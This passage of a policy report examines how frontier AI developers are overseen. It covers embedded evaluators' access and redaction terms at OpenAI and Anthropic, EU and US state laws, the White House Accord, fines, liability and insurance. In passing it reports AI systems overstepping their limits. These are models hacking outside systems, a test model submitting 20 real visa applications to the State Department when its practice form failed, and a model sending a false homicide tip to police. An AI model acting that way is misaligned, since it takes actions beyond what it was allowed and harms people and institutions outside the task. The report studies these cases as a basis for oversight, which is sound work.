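Goodfire has a different role. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to correct problems during training. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

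The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest. No evaluator in it has the power to stop a training run or a release.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Who pays | What the evaluator may publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR takes no fee | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it removed |
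| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews with staff | METR takes no fee | Its own conclusions | Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | Two reports | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
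| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | No fee, but OpenAI covers compute | A report on released models only | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public material |

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when missing evidence has weakened their conclusions, which METR and Redwood were not free to do in the summer. Readers who know that a company removed the results of the most important test can at least discount the reassuring results that remain.

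Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes how evaluators can reach the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings and can bring it disputes about access or redactions. The findings could therefore affect what OpenAI does even if the public never sees them.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because the dangers of internal use are among the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If its worst result comes from an unreleased model, the public will not learn of it, although the committee will.

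Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. For example, if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that may exist only in employees' memories.

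### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

When Altman agreed in September to match Anthropic's commitment, he spoke of "employee-like access". The November agreements provide much less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed an assessment and said outside researchers should ideally have the code and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one it had proposed.

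Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A new evaluator may not know which of thousands of files matters, but an engineer who has worked on the system for a year might.

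Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a hidden problem would therefore have to let the company know first, which could deter people even if OpenAI never intends to punish anyone.

A dispute in the autumn makes the rule more worrying. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The dismissals do not prove retaliation, but a company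 that wants candid interviews has to persuade its staff that talking to evaluators is safe.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they would test.

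These are reasonable points in defence of a first trial, but they do not address the complaint that OpenAI promised more. Some of the restrictions would also make sense in a permanent programme, such as screening Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, much as OpenAI might screen new employees. Letting OpenAI choose whom evaluators may question is harder to justify. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If that assessment keeps the same limits, it will be difficult to explain them as caution in a first trial.

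OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before the public sees them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of the principles the company published in September. The delay is sensible when evaluators find a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it can also keep a result from the public until it no longer matters. METR and Redwood finished their three weeks at OpenAI on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October. In between, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

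### Who do the evaluators depend on?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. Companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use is worth less to METR than a fee because it cannot pay salaries. However, losing it would harm METR if it supports research that METR could not otherwise afford.

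METR and Transluce need a company's permission much more than its money, because without access they have nothing to evaluate. Transluce is still working out the details of its larger 2027 assessment with OpenAI while it carries out the first. An evaluator in that position might soften a sentence or accept a doubtful redaction to keep the relationship going, without stating anything false. Companies also choose whom to invite, and may avoid groups they expect to be difficult.

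METR's experience gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that a critical report need not end a relationship. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May and received more access in August. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR weeks after the summer review had publicly described flaws in its monitoring. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny and had promised to admit evaluators, so refusing METR would have been embarrassing. They might behave differently with less scrutiny.

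Commercial ties create a more familiar conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself or more services to a developer has a reason to keep that developer happy.

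People also move between these organisations. Paul Christiano founded ARC, where METR began, and later became one of Anthropic's trustees. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field, because most people who can judge a training run learned to do so at a developer or alongside its staff. Nonprofits cannot match developers' pay, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which normally limit where someone may work for a time after leaving a sensitive job. Long restrictions would also make it harder to recruit evaluators.

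Evaluators might be more independent if someone other than the developer chose and paid them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was the central problem and that evaluators needed a viable business model. Donations avoid the conflict of interest but may not cover permanent teams at every large developer. A fund that all developers paid into could support more staff without letting any one company hire or dismiss an evaluator, but it would not help if companies could still refuse to let evaluators in.

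### Bank examiners and auditors

Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors has some basis. Government examiners work continuously with the largest American banks, so they too learn how an organisation behaves between formal tests and can question the people who run it.

Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices. AI evaluators, by contrast, work inside a company at its invitation, and one who finds something dangerous can write a report, inform a board committee or leave. Bank examiners also usually keep their findings secret, partly to avoid starting a panic among depositors. If AI evaluators copied that secrecy, they would lose the ability to publish, which is the strongest power they now have, without gaining the examiners' power to intervene.

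Legal powers also help only if supervisors use them in time. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside an AI company could fail in the same way, especially if each problem looks manageable when it first appears.

Financial auditing is closer to METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, since auditors check an account that a company has written about itself. The audited company also pays the auditors, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a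 board to inspect auditors' work.

Unlike an auditor, METR is not paid by the companies it examines, but they can also drop it more easily. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, because it must publish audited accounts. A developer that stops inviting evaluators may lose only some public trust. Auditors can also check accounts against detailed accounting rules, whereas evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its work, covers the conditions under which evaluators operate, such as access and independence, but does not set an acceptable level of danger.

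One possible remedy for heavy redaction is to copy the inspection of auditors, in which inspectors read an auditor's confidential working papers and judge whether the evidence supports the audit. A second group of experts could read METR's complete report on Anthropic. They could then tell the public whether the redacted findings support METR's conclusions, and whether safety required Anthropic to redact them, without revealing how the company speeds up its research.

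## 2025 to 2026: laws, regulators, liability and insurance

In August 2026, EU officials gained a legal right to inspect AI models, much as bank examiners can inspect banks. Several US states have passed narrower laws, and the federal government has relied mainly on promises from AI companies.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this group have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that national authorities enforce most of the Act, but the European Commission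 alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

For the first year the Commission could not punish a breach of these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission can first request documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*, if it gives its reasons and a deadline. If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Under *Article 93* it can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

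The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can therefore inspect a model, evaluate it and stop its sale. It has less freedom to publish what it finds, because it must protect trade secrets. Its authority before a release is also less certain, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that an American developer uses only internally. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

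OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share what they learned. The Commission could order its own evaluation, using a power it gained about three weeks after the attack.

### California, New York and Illinois

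California and New York ask much less of developers than the EU does.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
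| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with stricter rules above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

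SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable. If a large developer promises to run a certain test before every release and then skips it, California's attorney general can sue. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic in February 2026 from narrowing its promise to delay. SB 53 also bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Evaluators' contracts with developers include no such protection.

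New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. The final law still creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

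Illinois has gone further on outside checks, with SB 315 requiring annual safety audits from 2028. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that new California laws create a process for validating auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. SB 813 was originally more ambitious. It would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given a certified developer a defence in court if its model injured someone.

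### An attack below the reporting threshold

The attack on Hugging Face showed that SB 53 may reveal little about AI incidents. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can count even without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

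In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary federal guidance with a broader definition. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it covers any case in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and so compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, but excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, and they ask developers to keep records that nobody can alter undetected and to find the root cause before restarting a system.

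For example, one of Anthropic's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems, so this would probably not have been a critical incident in California, though it seems to fit the federal definition well.

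GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should extend beyond the largest developers. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, where researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A law that covers only companies with $500 million in revenue would not cover whoever released such a worm.

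Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also thinks Congress could set up a reporting system, but he attributes the recent failures to badly built test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them. He argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented these failures. If he is right, a regulator would not need to understand how a model thinks to prevent many of these incidents.

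### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence".

The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes four "layers of controls and audits":

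1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023, which did not specify who would check on the companies, but each company still picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The four layers also do not require publication, so an auditor who found that a company's controls had failed could tell only the board committee and still fully satisfy the Accord.

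Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

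### Clayton's task force and the FTC

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. On 15 October the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI.

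The force's language has been much tougher than its powers. Clayton has said the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the White House said its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A vice chair, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing a system for developers to warn the government about hacks and other failures. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter includes the question of whether the law should require developers to report them.

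The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand documents from companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC's powers might also give the Accord some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could call that deception.

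An earlier case shows the value and the limits of this approach. In 2011 the FTC charged Google with deceiving users about privacy. A year later it accused Google of breaking the resulting settlement, and the company paid $22.5 million, a record civil penalty at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times. The penalty equalled roughly five hours of Google's 2011 revenue, which was about $38 billion.

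The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Clayton's force. He can bring what his investigators learn into the policy discussion, but he has to investigate companies whose cooperation the force needs.

| Public body | See | Judge | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, models and source code | Compliance and systemic risk | Limited by trade secrets | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
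| California | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Whether a developer obeyed the law and its own framework | Anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | No power under SB 53 |
| New York, from 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports | Whether a developer obeyed the law | Mostly what developers must publish | No power under the RAISE Act |
| Clayton's force | What developers choose to report | Advises the president | Up to the White House | No power of its own |
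| FTC | Documents it demands | Unfair or deceptive practices | Complaints and settlements | Can seek a court order |

The table leaves out export controls, the power the US government has used most forcefully. In 2026 the government used them to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. Congress designed these controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Officials can act quickly under them, but aren't required to weigh the danger to the American public or explain their decisions to the public.

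### Would a 3% fine change a developer's mind?

In 2027, the Commission could fine Anthropic up to about $1.5 billion for a single breach if the company's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third. The limit is 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, so a matching fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about $50.2 billion.

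That rule favours companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion. If its revenue for the full year was $5 billion, the maximum fine in 2026 was about $150 million, which was less than one day's revenue by the third quarter.

Suppose Anthropic could release a new model before completing the tests EU law requires, and that being first would temporarily raise its revenue above the third-quarter rate. The next table assumes that each extra dollar of revenue costs 15 cents to serve, as in early 2026, and that Anthropic has already paid for the chips. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to cancel the gain.

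| Extra revenue from releasing first | How long it lasts | Gain after serving costs | Chance of the maximum fine needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 month | $0.24 billion | 16% |
| 10% | 3 months | $1.4 billion | 96% |
| 20% | 6 months | $5.8 billion | Even a certain fine is too small |

A 3% fine could therefore discourage a developer from cutting corners for a lead of a few weeks, but not for a lasting one. The fine is a weaker deterrent than the table suggests, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and may never discover the breach. A lead can also be worth more than the extra sales it brings, because it can raise the developer's share price. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 1% rise in its share price would add ten times the maximum fine to its owners' wealth.

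In this case, the Commission's power to stop sales is a much stronger threat than its power to fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that market for six months would cost the company about $5.8 billion, nearly four times the maximum fine and as much as the largest gain in the table.

American state penalties are tiny by comparison. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A violation might still be expensive, mostly because of the publicity and because people who were harmed could use a finding against the company in their own lawsuits.

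### Making developers pay for harm

Developers become liable only after something goes wrong, so the law doesn't have to specify safeguards in advance. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites. Courts may require more, since the victim in a typical negligence case has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when the evidence is in the developer's own training records.

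Incident reports could supply that evidence by showing what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that these details would help insurers and courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones, but that reporting them candidly could expose the company to lawsuits and prosecution.

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A law that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery would have applied only to the last few days of that delay, and it would give a company little reason to look harder for unnoticed incidents.

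GovAI suggests experimenting with safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can avoid a penalty. A safe harbour works best when the regulator gives up only its own fine. If it also blocked victims' claims, they could lose compensation in exchange for the company's candour. SB 813's original courtroom defence had a similar weakness, because a certificate could have helped protect a developer from lawsuits even if the certifier had missed the danger.

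### When insurers reduce risk

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the resulting reduction in harm a "net regulatory effect". But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers can counter it by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them, making them pay part of each loss, or requiring certain safeguards as a condition of coverage. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

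How much insurance helps depends on the premium. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs a company 10 and saves it 4. It also removes a 1-in-100 chance of a loss of 2,000 to outsiders, of which the company could pay only 500. Suppose a policy covers the full 2,000 and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

| Situation | Company's cost if it skips the safeguard | Company's cost if it adopts it | Cheaper choice |
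|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 9 (4 + 5 expected damages) | 10 | Skip |
| Insurance at a flat premium of 20 | 24 | 30 | Skip |
| Insurance at 20 without the safeguard, nothing with it | 24 | 10 | Adopt |

A flat premium makes the problem worse, because the company no longer risks losing even its own 500. A premium that depends on the safeguard solves the problem if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works. But if insurance is optional, the company would still go without it, because having neither insurance nor the safeguard costs it 9, while the best insured option costs 10.

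*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a narrow legal requirement to buy insurance, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the few largest developers would share one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to watch them closely, and its knowledge of the technology would make that monitoring useful. The law would also bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns to insure itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

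Insurance has often failed to have this effect. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A single mutual insurer would remove the pressure to underprice but would also give rival developers a shared interest in a low estimate of the danger. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

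Catastrophes are also the hardest losses to insure. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not insure against them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, but this warning fits what is known about the market. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, and one attack could hit thousands of their customers at once.

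The stock market listing has made Anthropic a better target for lawsuits, since it now has roughly $237 billion in cash. That would cover a $100 billion loss, at least until its payments for chips fall due, but less than half of a $500 billion loss, which is within the range Amodei fears from an attack by a swarm of agents.

The US system for insuring nuclear power offers a partial solution. Since 1957, US law has required reactor operators to buy private insurance and has limited their liability beyond it. Operators must now also contribute after an accident at any operator's reactor, and together the two sources provide about $16 billion. AI developers could fund a much larger pool. But someone else would bear losses above the pool's limit, and if companies expect the government to do so, they have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

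### Who should be in charge?

Trump and his adviser David Sacks want companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Developers know their systems best and can act within hours, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's executives had the expertise and authority to act on internal safety warnings, yet the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that they had brushed the warnings aside months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026).

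California's legislators, among others, see a role for private auditors under state supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more complete version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which governments set the goals and license private regulators to meet them. These regulators could pay better salaries than a government agency and change their methods faster. But if developers choose who regulates them, they can pick the most lenient regulator. The state could prevent this by assigning regulators itself and revoking the licences of those that miss obvious problems, but it would need enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad audit.

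The main objection to direct regulation by states is that their agencies lack expertise. California's developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York chose a department that supervises banks and insurers. These agencies can hire specialists or, like the European Commission, appoint outside experts, but developers that pay in shares would be competing for the same people. Supporters such as Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, can answer that Congress has not acted and that states are the only American governments with binding rules of this kind.

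OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, and Amodei has set out five things he wants in AI legislation, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. Some Democrats want federal rules for a different reason. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that Clayton's force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. One national regulator could afford to hire more experts than fifty states and would spare companies from conflicting demands.

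It would also give lobbyists a single target. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues that the regulation large AI companies propose is "tantamount to self-regulation". Federal practice in 2026 gives his worry some support. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to clarify its rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. It is hard for a company to object that larger rivals helped shape rules it cannot read. Public rules and open consultations would make capture easier to spot, but would not rule it out.

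Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks a strong general law would struggle to win that many votes, but that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress might succeed. He says four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

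Others want an international body. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and Anthropic made a broadly similar proposal for global coordination in June 2026. Trump responds to almost any binding limit by saying that the United States would lose ground to China. This is a serious objection to a law that makes only American companies wait, especially if a Chinese developer could use the time to catch up. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents or admit inspectors, which takes some staff time and causes a developer some embarrassment but hardly slows its next model.
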